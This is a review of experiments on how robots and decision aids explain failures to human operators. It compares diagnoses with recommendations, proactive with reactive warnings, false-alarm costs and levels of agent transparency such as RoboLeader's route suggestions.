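Success was lowest when the advice was 90% accurate, and higher at both 80% and 100%. Banerjee and colleagues read this dip as likely evidence of overtrust. On their account, people stay alert when a system errs often but come to follow it when it errs only occasionally. They also noticed that the dip seemed to be missing when people had both kinds of suggestion, and inferred that the diagnoses may have made people aware enough of the situation to resist bad recommendations.

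The overtrust account is hard to accept for the recommendation groups, because someone who always followed the top recommendation would almost certainly have succeeded, even with the less accurate advice. A wrong step typically adds about two moves, one to take it and one to undo it. For the hardest failure, a participant who always complied would need about nine moves at 90% accuracy and about eleven at 80%, well within the limit of 20. People who ran out of moves must mostly have been choosing their own actions. Median compliance was lowest, at 55%, in the group that had recommendations alone at 90% accuracy. The differences in compliance were not significant, but overtrust should have produced the opposite pattern. Banerjee and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire only on usability, not on trust.

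The dip may be partly due to chance. The 80% and 90% groups were treated identically until the fifth move, and three of the four failures can be solved by then. The statistical evidence for the dip is about as strong as the evidence that recommendations help, but the dip was small and contradicted the researchers' hypothesis, while the benefit of recommendations was large and expected. A group of 20 people with a true success rate of 75% will have 12 or fewer successes about one time in ten, and the experiment had ten groups.

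The evidence that diagnoses protect people is weaker still. The statistical model had no interaction term for aid and accuracy, so the claim rests on the plotted group averages, and Banerjee and colleagues word it cautiously. The group with the lowest success rate had diagnoses. Most importantly, the paper acknowledges that the two aids were always wrong on the same moves, so nobody saw a correct diagnosis next to a bad recommendation. A diagnosis should be most useful in that case, because a crew in the spacecraft cabin that reads "leak in the hull" beside "open the backup supply valve" has a reason to stop.

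Das, Kim and Chernova (2022) provide better support for the idea in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*. They had 105 novices plan work in a simulated restaurant with a system that sometimes recommended poor actions. One group saw only the recommended action. A second also saw the subgoal it served; in a car factory, such a message might read "Attach the lights to finish the internal assembly." A third saw how each action would make later ones possible. The second group detected and avoided more bad recommendations than either other group and performed better overall. They also coped better once the system stopped giving advice.

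A subgoal is easy to check. Someone who knows that the next job is the internal assembly can tell at a glance that fastening a wheel isn't part of it. Other kinds of explanation may give people nothing to check. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time. People followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of trials with the overall advice alone, 63.9% with explanations added, and 66.9% when they also saw separate advice for each type of input. But these additions didn't make people any better at telling right advice from wrong. They made people follow the adviser more often, which raised the scores because the adviser was usually right. The persuasive explanation in the earlier worked example shows the same pattern.

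### What people learn from a bare failure message

Banerjee and colleagues compared diagnoses and recommendations with no message. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) included something closer to a status report. A simulated robot had to move an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter. When it failed, one group read only which action had failed: "Robot could not find the object." A second group also read the context, meaning the cause of the failure, in this case that the object was hidden from view. Two more groups each read one of these messages plus some history, the last step the robot had completed. A fifth group got no message.

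The researchers analyzed results from 70 people on Mechanical Turk, excluding ten others who made no mistakes in the first stage and so were probably not novices. In the first stage, each person identified the causes of six failures and suggested remedies without help. In the second, they did the same for twelve more failures with their group's message. The researchers then compared each person's F1 scores in the two stages. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when people miss a correct answer or give a wrong one.

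People who read about the context of a failure improved more at finding its cause than those who read nothing (*p* = 0.0012) or only about the failed action (*p* = 0.014). Context also helped people choose a remedy better than no message did (*p* = 0.007), but Das and colleagues report no significant advantage over the bare failure message. The study therefore supports explanations over status reports for understanding a failure, but leaves open whether they also lead to better repairs.

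History helped less, and messages with both context and history worked best. They were especially useful for failures inside the robot's hardware or software, which leave no visible sign in the room. For these failures, people who read the full message improved more than people without one, both at finding the cause (*p* = 0.0018) and at choosing the remedy (*p* = 0.044).

The researchers had written those messages by hand, which would not be practical for a robot in service. They therefore trained neural networks to write them from the robot's internal state. The networks got the explanation exactly right in about 82% of cases on average. The researchers tested the best one with 41 people in an office scene that was not in its training data. Its messages helped people find the cause about as well as the handwritten ones did. Compared with no message, the handwritten messages significantly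 improved remedies (*p* = 0.038), while the network's messages narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.060). With 12 to 15 people per group, the study could not have detected a moderate difference between the two kinds of message.

In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023) adapted these messages for a robot that inspects industrial sites far from its operator. Their 238 online participants watched videos of a simulated robot failing in a gas station, for instance because its battery was low. Participants identified the fault before and after reading the robot's message, which shows how the message changed their minds more directly than comparing groups would. A control group read only a restatement of the robot's goal.

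People identified the fault more accurately after reading a message with context. Messages without context, which only reported that the robot could not follow its path, did not improve accuracy and may have slightly misled people. Messages with history but no context were the most worrying. They described the robot setting off, slowing down and stopping, and people who read them became significantly more confident in their answers but no more accurate. A detailed status report can apparently feel like an explanation. An operator who feels sure of the wrong fault is likely to act on it sooner and check less.

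Trust ratings on a seven-item scale were highest for context with history, and significantly higher than for either the control message or the bare failed action. Context alone improved people's answers but did not significantly raise their trust. Robb and colleagues asked people to diagnose the failure but not to repair the robot.

Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) studied physical repair in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*. In their laboratory, 55 people who had never worked with a robot helped one to fill a shelf. The robot failed on nine of 16 objects, and all of its spoken messages included the remedy. The shortest kind named the failed action and gave an instruction, such as "I can't pick up the object" and then "Hand it to me." Longer ones added the cause, and the longest also mentioned the last step that had gone well. Success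 depended on the type of failure as well as on how much the robot explained. This is plausible because "Hand it to me" is enough instruction for an object on a table, whereas other repairs need more detail. Khanna and colleagues timed each repair from when the robot stopped talking, so their repair times leave out the extra seconds that a longer explanation takes.

### Describing the situation or telling people what to do

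Other researchers make a similar distinction between descriptive guidance, which shows the state of the world and leaves the decision to the operator, and prescriptive guidance, which recommends an action. A diagnosis is one kind of descriptive guidance. Two studies from 2022 compared the two kinds, and their results seem to conflict with those of Banerjee and colleagues and with each other.

In *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey put 180 online participants under time pressure. The participants defended cities in a video game in which three missiles appeared every four or five seconds. About 30% of the missiles were not heading for a city and could be ignored, and drifting clouds hid some of the others. In some sessions an automated agent aimed for the participants and chose wrongly 20%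 of the time. Each of six groups of 30 people tried a different visual aid. The table gives the results for sessions in which people had the visual aid and did their own aiming. The change in score compares their F1, which rewards hitting threatening missiles and avoiding harmless ones, with their F1 in a session without any help.

| Visual aid | What it showed | Researchers' label | Change in score | Trust (1 to 7) |
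|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat shapes | Which missiles were threats | Prescriptive | −0.04 | 3.25 |
| Priority numbers | Which missiles to target first | Descriptive | +0.05 | 3.72 |
| Threat prioritisation | Threats, marked by importance | Prescriptive | +0.04 | 4.27 |
| Missile paths | Where each missile was heading | Descriptive | +0.04 | 4.75 |
| Agent's plan | The order in which the agent would aim | Prescriptive | −0.08 | 4.05 |
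| Performance graph | Whether the team was doing better or worse | Descriptive | +0.01 | 4.30 |

Daronnat and colleagues conclude that descriptive aids worked better than prescriptive ones, although one sentence in their discussion says the opposite. The averages match the conclusion, at about +0.03 for descriptive aids and −0.03 for prescriptive ones. But it is odd that the priority numbers are labelled descriptive and the threat shapes prescriptive. The priority numbers showed which missiles to shoot first, which is a recommendation, while the threat shapes only classified the missiles, which is closer to a diagnosis. Swapping these two labels brings both averages to about zero, and the advantage of descriptive aids disappears.

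The poor result for the threat shapes may be misleading. That group scored about 0.83 without help, while the other five scored between 0.71 and 0.74, so it had less room to improve and was more likely to score lower the second time. Even after its score fell, it was still the highest of the six groups. Practice may also explain part of the gain in the groups that improved, because everyone played the session without help first.

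Trust ratings did not follow performance. The priority numbers improved performance the most but received the second-lowest trust rating, while the missile paths improved it nearly as much and received the highest. Unlike a priority number, a path shows why a missile matters. Ratings of workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly among the six aids.

Participants in the second study had more time to think. In *Descriptive and Prescriptive Visual Guidance to Improve Shared Situational Awareness* (Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes, 2022), 19 people searched for four hidden mines on a grid of 45 squares, which headsets projected onto the floor. They took turns with a virtual drone that scanned the squares with an imperfect sensor. The drone showed them arrows to the next square worth checking, a heatmap of how likely each square was to hide a mine, or both. Participants were told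 to finish as quickly as possible, but nothing happened while they stood and thought.

| Guidance | Time to finish | Time per move | Average trust rank (3 = most trusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows | 253 s | 8.6 s | 1.32 |
| Heatmap | 297 s | 10.4 s | 2.16 |
| Both | 237 s | 8.7 s | 2.52 |

People moved faster with arrows than with the heatmap, but they trusted the heatmap more. The arrows sometimes reversed direction when the drone updated its estimates, which frustrated participants because they couldn't see why. With both, they finished about a minute sooner than with the heatmap alone, and they trusted the combination most.

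The advantage of the combined guidance is less certain than that of the arrows. Participants always used the combined guidance last, after two rounds of practice, and practice alone could explain its 17-second advantage over the arrows, which was not significant. The performance measures covered only speed and the number of moves. Tabrez and colleagues did not report how many mines people set off by accident, so people may have played faster by being less careful.

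*Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust*, a later summary by Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes, reports that with arrows alone some people trusted the drone too much and others too little, and that adding the heatmap moved both groups toward a middle level of trust. It also treats as established that the heatmap made people more independent. The original figures are less decisive. People followed 83% of the recommended moves with arrows alone and 78% with both aids, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.20). When decisions to defuse a mine were left out, the rates were 90% and 83%, a difference closer to significance (*p* = 0.056).

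### How far the tasks explain the disagreement

Most of the disagreement can be explained by how much work remains once the operator knows what is happening. In the missile game almost none remains, because any missile heading for a city needs shooting down, so a line showing its path amounts to an instruction. Priority numbers, threat prioritisation and missile paths all improved scores by about the same amount, although the first two indicated which missiles to shoot and the third showed only where the missiles were going.

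The kitchen failures that Das and colleagues studied were similar, because each cause had exactly one remedy. If one object hides another, somebody has to move the one in front. It makes sense that messages about the cause helped people choose remedies, even though they never mentioned a remedy.

In the mock apartment, by contrast, people with a correct diagnosis still had to find a sequence of three to seven actions in a list of 17, which was the hard part for a novice. Recommendations removed the need to plan. The mine search falls in between, since the heatmap showed where mines were likely to be but participants had to plan their own route. They could finish the task with the heatmap, but more slowly than with arrows.

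A diagnosis can replace a recommendation when the remedy is obvious from the cause, but it is not enough when the operator has to plan the repair. Experts should need recommendations less often, and Banerjee and colleagues note that diagnoses might be more useful to them. Time pressure should make recommendations more necessary because it leaves less time to plan, but none of these studies compared the same task with and without a deadline.

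This account comes from comparing experiments after the fact, and the experiments also differ in their displays, participants and measures. It doesn't explain the missile game, where the agent's plan was prescriptive but produced the worst change in score, probably because lines between targets showed where the agent would aim next without making clear which missiles mattered. A direct test would keep the robot and the messages the same and vary only the number of steps between the cause and the repair. Including both novices and experts would show whether the number of steps matters less to experts. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) studies operators of varying expertise supervising a robot that explores tunnels under a time limit. It examines when they step in, how well they help and whether they like the robot to ask, but does not compare diagnoses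 with recommendations.

### When an explanation counts as actionable

Whether an explanation is actionable depends partly on its reader, and researchers have measured actionability in different ways. According to *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026), some have tested whether programmers can fix a program that behaves unexpectedly, and others have tested whether people can change an outcome or achieve a result they want. The paper defines actionability broadly, as the ability to support practical action.

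The researchers interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about realistic scenarios to find out what people would do with different kinds of information. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with an AI system's help, and the teachers imagined placing students in courses. From the answers, the researchers compiled 12 categories of information and 60 distinct actions. Some actions involve the AI system, such as asking it for more information, and others involve the outside world, such as calling a pharmacist. The rest are changes in a person's own mind, such as understanding the model, comparing options or deciding to trust the system. These mental changes made up 2,190 of the roughly 2,660 actions counted, or about 82%.

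The count comes from what people expected to do with a mock screen that did not respond, so it is weak evidence of what they would do in an emergency. It does show how much an evaluation would miss if it recorded only clicks. For anomalies, though, the broad definition is too broad, because it would include the people in Robb and colleagues' experiment who changed their minds in response to a message but became more confident without becoming more correct. By the narrower test of preventing or fixing the anomaly, the most effective aid in the mock apartment was a recommendation with no reason attached, which is a reason not to equate explanation with usefulness.

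An operator also needs a way to act on what they learn. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) makes this point about robots that can explain a mistaken belief but offer no way to correct it. Learning that the robot has confused a cup with a bowl does not help someone get the cup. The baseline version of Daphne-AT had the same problem because it could not take in crew observations.

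*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) lists what a decision aid should provide, including reasons for its recommendations, the consequences of possible actions and a warning when a problem is beyond its abilities. Knowing the consequences would be valuable in an emergency. A crew told that "opening the backup valve will restore pressure unless the hull is leaking" would know what to do and how to tell if that action was wrong. None of the robot-failure experiments covered here tested such a message.

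### Whether the robot can find the cause

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the fault because they had created it. A real robot must identify the fault itself, and recent studies show that some faults are much harder to identify than others. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) reports that AI models could diagnose from camera images why a robot had failed to detect an object. The cause of a failed grasp was mostly invisible from outside, although the robot's internal sensors had recorded it. The models behaved the same whether or not the images could reveal the cause, so an operator could not tell from their behavior which diagnoses to doubt.

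A wrong or incomplete diagnosis makes a robot less likely to recover from a failure, even when no human is involved. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026) examined 386 blocked attempts by a robot using both arms, and replayed each one with different corrections. Some attempts had failed because of bad timing, some because the robot pushed too weakly, and some for both reasons. Of the 119 that failed for both reasons, correcting the timing alone fixed three, pushing harder alone fixed none, and doing both fixed 81. A system that always named a single cause repaired 211 of the 386 attempts within two tries.

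A simpler strategy did much better. It checked only whether the two arms' movements had overlapped, applied the matching correction, and applied both corrections if that failed. It repaired 297 attempts within two tries, as many as a system given the true cause. On the first try, however, it repaired only 200, while the system given the true cause repaired 289. A rough diagnosis with a fallback may therefore be enough when an operator has time for a second try, but an operator with only one try before the deadline needs the right diagnosis.

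## Warnings before a failure and explanations after it

The robots in the experiments above explained failures after they happened. If a robot could predict that its next step would fail, someone might fix the problem in time. In *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018) made an early case for proactive explanations in teams of people and agents. These explanations were meant to prevent surprise, because a person surprised by an agent's action may mistake it for a fault and lose trust. Preventing the failure itself is harder, because the robot first has to predict it.

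### How a robot can predict its own failure

Many robots carry out tasks with a behavior tree, a branching structure that orders the steps. *Addressing Failures in Robotics using Vision-Based Language Models (VLMs) and Behavior Trees* (2024) gives the standard account. Each leaf of the tree is either a skill, such as grasping an object, or a condition to check, such as whether the gripper is empty. The nodes above the leaves control the order. A sequence node succeeds only if all its branches succeed, while a fallback node succeeds if any one of them does. Each node returns success, failure or, if it hasn't finished, running.

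A tree like this also helps a robot explain itself. *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees* (Han, Giger and colleagues, 2021) sorted the nodes into goals, subgoals, steps and actions, so that a robot could give a short answer first and more detail if someone asked. However, the tree registers a failure only after an action has failed, and it shows which action failed but not why.

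Assumption checkers can supply the cause, often sooner. Gautam, Whiting and colleagues (2022) note in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* that all of a robot's decision-making software relies on assumptions. They tested a simulated robot that had to cross a maze to its charger within a time limit. Its mapping software assumed that the camera image had little noise and that nothing except the charger was red. Its steering software assumed that the robot moved straight when told to. For almost every assumption, the researchers wrote a small program that continually tested whether it still held. Some of these checks can run before the robot sets off, but others, such as whether it is nearing the charger at the expected rate, have to wait until it moves.

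The robot then used the results to forecast its arrival. It first calculated how long the trip would take under normal conditions, allowing four seconds for each straight segment of the path plus 1.2 times the distance divided by its top speed. For example, a hypothetical 100-metre path with five segments would take 20 + 24 = 44 seconds at a top speed of 5 metres per second. The robot then found the 15 moments from past trips that were most similar to the present one, comparing which assumptions had failed as well as other features, and checked how much longer than forecast those trips had taken. If they typically took 1.5 times as long, the new estimate would be 66 seconds. The limit in the first maze was 60 seconds, so the robot could warn that it would probably be late.

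In 41 runs in each of four mazes, runs took longer when the robot's assumptions were violated more often, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. But a robot can still succeed when one of its assumptions is false, so warning people about every violation would raise false alarms.

LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, built assumption checkers into the behavior tree of a robot that packed gearbox parts. Suppose a worker moves a bin while the robot is reaching for a screw it has located inside. Without checkers, the gripper closes on nothing at the old position, the grasping action fails, and the robot can report only that it could not grasp the screw. A checker that compares the screw's present position with the planned one lets the robot stop before the gripper closes. The robot may then look for the screw again, since the part of the tree that detects screws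 allows up to three retries. If the bin has moved only slightly, the robot can recover without interrupting anyone. Otherwise, it can tell the worker that the bin has moved and that it will not be able to pick up a screw.

The weakness of this method is that somebody has to think of every assumption. Israelsen and Ahmed (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, point out that the software for a complex task may depend on an enormous number of them. Even in the simple maze, Gautam and colleagues wrote no checker for the camera's position because writing one was too difficult. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, add that the effort this method takes could have gone into making the robot better at its job. When such a robot gives no warning, people can conclude only that it has detected none of the problems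 its designers anticipated.

Language models may reduce the manual work. *BTGenBot-2* (2026) describes a system that writes behavior trees from plain instructions and can replace part of a tree when a step fails. The 2024 system uses vision-based models to add conditions the designers left out. Both systems respond to failures that have already occurred, although a condition added after one failure could help the robot predict the next.

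### Three messages about the same failure

LeMasurier and colleagues tested three kinds of robot message on 186 online participants. Each participant watched three videos of the robot working beside a person, each with a different kind of message and a different failure caused by the person. The screw bin was empty, the person had moved it, or the caddy meant to receive the screw was out of reach. The bare notice was always "I could not complete my task." The reactive explanation named the failed subgoal and action, as in "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw." The proactive explanation came before the robot attempted the action that would fail and gave the violated assumption as the reason. For the empty bin, it would be something like "There are no screws in the bin, so I will not be able to pick screw."

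After each video, participants rated their trust in the robot on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.66 for the bare notice, 4.08 for the reactive explanation and 4.47 for the proactive one, and all three differences were significant. Four is the neutral point, so even the proactive explanation left people only slightly trusting on average. The difference between the reactive and proactive explanations was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. Preferences were more decisive, with 127 people favouring the proactive explanation, 49 the reactive one and seven the bare notice, while three gave another answer.

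Participants also chose the cause of each failure from a list. The table shows how many chose correctly.

| Failure | Bare notice | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The messages mattered least when the bin moved, probably because viewers could see it happen. They mattered most for the caddy, where the video showed the robot, the screw and the caddy but not how far the arm could reach.

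After the reactive explanation of the empty bin, 52% of participants wrongly concluded that there were screws in the bin and the robot had failed to detect them. Only 5% made that mistake after the bare notice, when the most common answer was "Not Sure". It was true that the robot had not detected a screw, but that wording suggests a problem with the camera. A worker misled by it might clean the lens or change the lighting instead of refilling the bin. Across all three failures, participants were also more confident in their answers after a reactive explanation than after a bare notice. Robb and colleagues similarly found that messages about a robot's history raised confidence without improving accuracy.

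### Earlier or better explained

The proactive explanation came earlier than the reactive one and named a better cause, so the experiment can't show which difference produced the benefit. The content alone could explain most of the improvement in diagnosis, because Das and colleagues also improved diagnosis with messages about the cause that came after the failure.

Participants rated the proactive message 5.52 out of seven for coming at an appropriate time, compared with 4.35 for the reactive message and 3.76 for the bare notice. These ratings don't isolate the effect of timing either. The robot gave the reactive message and the bare notice at the same point, so the difference between their ratings must come from something else. People apparently judge a delay less harshly when they get some information at the end of it. A better experiment would add a late message with the full cause and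 an early one that says only that the robot is about to fail.

The other limit is that participants only watched and did not refill the bin or push the caddy closer, so the experiment did not test whether a warning prevents failures. Every warning was also correct. People might like early messages less if they had to stop their own work to help a robot and sometimes found nothing wrong.

### Pilots who could act on a warning

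Participants could respond to problems in NASA's 2024 simulation, which Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues describe in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. In some trials, one drone's battery began to drain unusually fast. In others, a weather inversion reduced visibility for all four. Each pilot faced both problems with and without the teaming assistant, in trials of about 15 minutes.

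The assistant showed the risk to the mission as a number from 0 to 100, with a small graph of the last four minutes, and sent a chat message whenever the risk changed. When the risk reached 50, it also recommended a response, such as sending a drone back to base, and preselected it on the screen. Pilots could type "why" or hover over the number to find out why the risk had changed. Without the assistant, pilots still had the battery and weather information and the same list of responses, but they had to notice the problem themselves.

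| Pilots who responded | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Battery fault | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Weather inversion | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Dulchinos and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and report no significant difference in performance, but the battery result is hard to attribute to chance. All eight pilots who missed the fault without the assistant acted on it with the assistant. If the assistant had no effect, a split of eight to none in either direction would occur in about one in 128 experiments. The weather result is weaker evidence, since a split of five to none would occur in about one in 16.

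Pilots with the assistant also responded sooner. In the weather trials, they took an average of 34 seconds from the start of the event to their first response, compared with 67 seconds for pilots without it. The 67-second average leaves out the five pilots who never responded, so the comparison understates the difference.

The pilots' trust and workload ratings did not differ significantly with and without the assistant. Trust averaged 4.55 out of five with it and 4.33 without it, and workload was low in both conditions. Trust had little room to rise, and the pilots may have been rating the whole control station rather than the assistant. Situation awareness scores were almost identical, at 27.25 with the assistant and 27.40 without it, even though most pilots had missed the battery fault when working alone. The pilots rated their own awareness on SART, and people who have missed a fault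 don't know to lower their scores for it.

This experiment supports warnings but provides little evidence about explanations. The assistant combined an alert with a recommendation and gave reasons only on request. Several pilots said it should give them unprompted. The alerts were scripted, and the recommendations always suited the problem. Nine of the ten pilots followed them in both trials, and the tenth acted on one problem before the recommendation appeared. Because no recommendation was wrong, the results don't show whether the pilots relied on the assistant sensibly or out of automation bias. The warning came after the fault but before the loss of the drone, since the battery was already draining when the risk began to rise.

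### Detecting errors from people's reactions

*Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) uses "proactive" in another sense, to mean that a robot tries to detect its own error before the person working with it reports it. The error-detection system monitors the person's facial movements and speech for signs that something has gone wrong, and combines them with the robot's status and information about the task. If the signs are ambiguous, the robot asks the person whether there was an error.

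If a robot is about to put a part in the wrong place, it could matter that the person doesn't have to wait for a report. But this method can't prevent the original error, and it works only if the person has noticed something, so it would not have helped the eight pilots who overlooked the draining battery.

### Using the time before a person takes over

A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. The pilots in NASA's weather trials needed about half a minute even with a recommendation already selected. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found people are likely to need more than 20 seconds to take control of a highly automated inland vessel, even in simple scenarios. It also cites another study in which operators' results depended on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to take over.

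Christensen and colleagues propose that the ship should do something cautious in the meantime. When a monitor raises an alert, the software marks up to 15 short paths over open water on the camera image. An AI model that can interpret images then picks one of these paths, or keeps the vessel where it is, to gain time for the operator. To help the operator use that time, the model also describes the scene, why it matters and what it will do, in at most 15 words each. The operator can take over with a joystick at any moment.

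The researchers tried this with five people and a real five-metre vessel in a sheltered harbour. The anomaly was a flag that warns of divers in the water, and the researchers triggered the alert by hand. All five took control and reached the dock safely, but the model needed about 30 seconds to produce its choice and explanation, longer than some takeovers last. Participants also found the text too long to read while acting, although it was only a few dozen words. Several could not tell whether the vessel was already carrying out the manoeuvre or just suggesting it. They wanted shorter text and markings on the camera view, where they were already looking.

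Faster models from 2025 took about six seconds. In tests on 40 images, one scored 0.83 out of 1 for understanding the scene, compared with 0.87 for the model used in the harbour. Both scored lower on the diver flag, at 0.53 and 0.59. When models misread a scene, they sometimes still gave sensible general advice, such as slowing down. An operator could easily take this as a sign that the model had recognised the danger.

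### False alarms and the cost of interrupting

Christensen and colleagues tested the alert monitor separately. It turns each camera image into a one-sentence description and compares the sentence with descriptions of 1,000 ordinary scenes. If none is similar enough, it raises an alert. It caught all ten artificial anomalies in the test and wrongly flagged about 4% of 100 ordinary images. Catching all ten is encouraging, but a monitor that misses a quarter of anomalies would still do so about one time in 18.

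The monitor's 4% false alarm rate is a bigger problem than it sounds. The monitor processes an image every one or two seconds. At the slower rate, it would check 1,800 images an hour and wrongly flag about 72 of them. If one image in 1,000 showed a real anomaly, only about 2.4% of the flagged images would be genuine, even if the monitor caught every anomaly. The operator would probably face fewer separate alerts than this, because successive images look alike and false alarms would come in clusters. The designers could also make the monitor wait for three flagged images in a row before alerting the operator, but this would use up another two to four seconds of the warning time.

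Whether a warning is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that the failure is really coming, *B* the time that a correct warning saves and *C* the time that a needless one wastes. The warning pays off on average when *pB* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose that losing a drone would set the work back an hour and that checking a false alarm takes 30 seconds. A warning is then worth giving even if failure is only about 1% likely. For the screw bin, a correct warning might save 20 seconds and a needless one might waste 10, so the robot should speak only if failure is at least 33% likely. These figures are invented, but they show why one threshold would not suit both machines.

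The formula treats each warning separately, so it overrates a system that gives many of them. At 30 seconds each, 72 false alarms would occupy an operator for 36 minutes of every hour. An operator supervising a drone swarm could get alerts from many vehicles at once. Operators in that position would soon start ignoring alerts, and their low trust would be well calibrated, since very few alerts are genuine.

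People can also dislike interruptions that help them. *When May I Help You?* (2026) compared proactive and reactive robots that helped groups solve puzzles. Among the 36 participants who had experience with robots, those with the proactive robot finished one of the puzzles in an average of 247 seconds, compared with 599 seconds for those with the reactive robot. Yet the experienced participants rated the proactive robot as less intelligent, and one statistical test suggested that it made them more uncomfortable. The 20 inexperienced participants tended to rate it as more competent and less discomforting. These subgroups are small, and helping with a puzzle is different from warning about a failure, but the results suggest that trained operators may dislike a system that intervenes early, even if they work faster with it.

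A system can also check a suspected problem before acting on it. The robot in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* reduces false positives by asking the person whether there has been an error, but each question is a small interruption. Higher stakes raise *B* in the formula, which favors more questions, but they can also raise *C*, because a needless question may do more damage during delicate work.

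Including a good reason in each alert could reduce the time operators spend on false alarms. An operator who sees only "anomaly detected" has to search the whole scene, whereas one who sees "smoke on the dock to the right" knows where to look. If that cut the time for each check from 30 seconds to five, the 72 false alarms would take up six minutes an hour instead of 36. None of these experiments measured how quickly operators dismiss a false alarm with and without a reason.

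## Missions with several vehicles: how much reasoning to show

An operator who directs several vehicles has to judge plans as well as alarms. In the experiments covered here, a software agent proposes which vehicle to send or which road a convoy should take, and one person accepts or overrides the plan, often while watching camera feeds and answering messages. The agent is sometimes wrong because it lacks information the operator has, such as a commander's latest order. The operator needs to see enough of the agent's reasoning to notice what information is missing, but reading more of it takes attention away from the other tasks.

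### The transparency model

Much of this research uses the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Its three levels are meant to support the three levels of situation awareness. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes Level 1 as information about what is happening and what the agent is trying to do, Level 2 as the agent's reasoning, and Level 3 as what the agent expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and what is uncertain. Displays are usually cumulative, so an operator with Level 3 information also sees Levels 1 and 2.

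Suppose a sensor detects an intruder at the north gate of a military base at night. The agent might show this invented plan.

| Level | Text added to the display |
|---|---|
| 1: goal and action | Goal: identify the intruder at the north gate. Plan: send Drone 2; Robot 5 takes over its patrol. |
| 2: reasoning | Reason: it is dark, and Drone 2 is the nearest vehicle with a thermal camera. |
| 3: projection and uncertainty | Expected result: arrival in 3 minutes, with an 80% chance of finding the intruder. Uncertain: the wind could add 2 minutes. |

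Suppose a technician has just reported that Drone 2's thermal camera is broken, but the agent doesn't have this information. An operator with only the Level 1 text has to remember that the job needs a thermal camera. The Level 2 text shows the faulty assumption. Level 3 doesn't help with this error, because the agent calculated the 80% assuming that the camera works. Level 3 would help more if the operator knew that the intruder was about to leave, since a plan that takes three to five minutes might then be too slow.

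The full text has 54 words. At four words a second, a fairly ordinary reading speed, it takes 13 to 14 seconds to read. The first two levels take about eight seconds, and the first alone takes four or five.

### RoboLeader's reasons

Wright and colleagues tested one part of the model with RoboLeader, an agent designed to manage a team of robots for one supervisor. In their first experiment, 60 people with an average age of 21 guided a simulated convoy of their own vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. Each person completed three half-hour missions. Six times per mission, RoboLeader suggested leaving the planned route because of possible danger ahead, and two of the six suggestions were wrong. Participants could catch the errors by reading messages from their commander, who might report that the danger had passed. They also had to look for hostile figures in the camera feeds and answer 18 questions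 per mission about the situation.

One group of 20 read only that RoboLeader recommended a change of route. A second group also read the reason, such as a possible improvised explosive device on the road. The third group read the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information. The messages show different amounts of Level 2 reasoning, not the three SAT levels, and even the longest contains no forecast.

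| Message | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Time to decide | Trust (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 7.6 s | 58.6 |
| With reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 7.5 s | 54.4 |
| With reason and age of information | 2.65 | 0.75 | 8.1 s | 61.6 |

A short reason cut the number of wrong suggestions people accepted by almost two thirds (*p* = 0.001) and did not measurably slow them down. In the terms of the earlier worked example, *b*, the rate at which people accepted wrong suggestions, fell from 0.54 to 0.19, while *a*, the rate for correct suggestions, did not measurably change from about 0.9. An explanation that helps people tell correct suggestions from wrong ones produces this pattern. Total correct decisions rose from 78% to 87%, a difference just short of significance (*p* = 0.053).

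The benefit of showing the agent's reason depends on how often the agent is wrong. If RoboLeader had been right 95% of the time and people had accepted its right and wrong suggestions at the same rates as in the experiment, both groups would have made about 90% of their decisions correctly. The reason would have made little difference because there would have been few errors to catch. Showing it could still be worthwhile if one wrong turn does far more harm than several unnecessary refusals, as it might on a mined road.

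A designer who relied on trust ratings would have chosen the wrong message. The group that made the best decisions reported the least trust, significantly less than the group with the longest message, and rated the system less usable than either other group did. Wright and colleagues suggest that a moderate amount of reasoning made people more critical of each suggestion, a reasonable attitude when the agent is wrong a third of the time.

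Overall workload ratings did not differ significantly among the three groups, and neither did eye-tracking measures from 36 of the participants. People who read the longest message reported less time pressure and frustration than those who read only the reason, but the overall differences on these two subscales did not meet the researchers' strict threshold.

### Whether the longest message did harm

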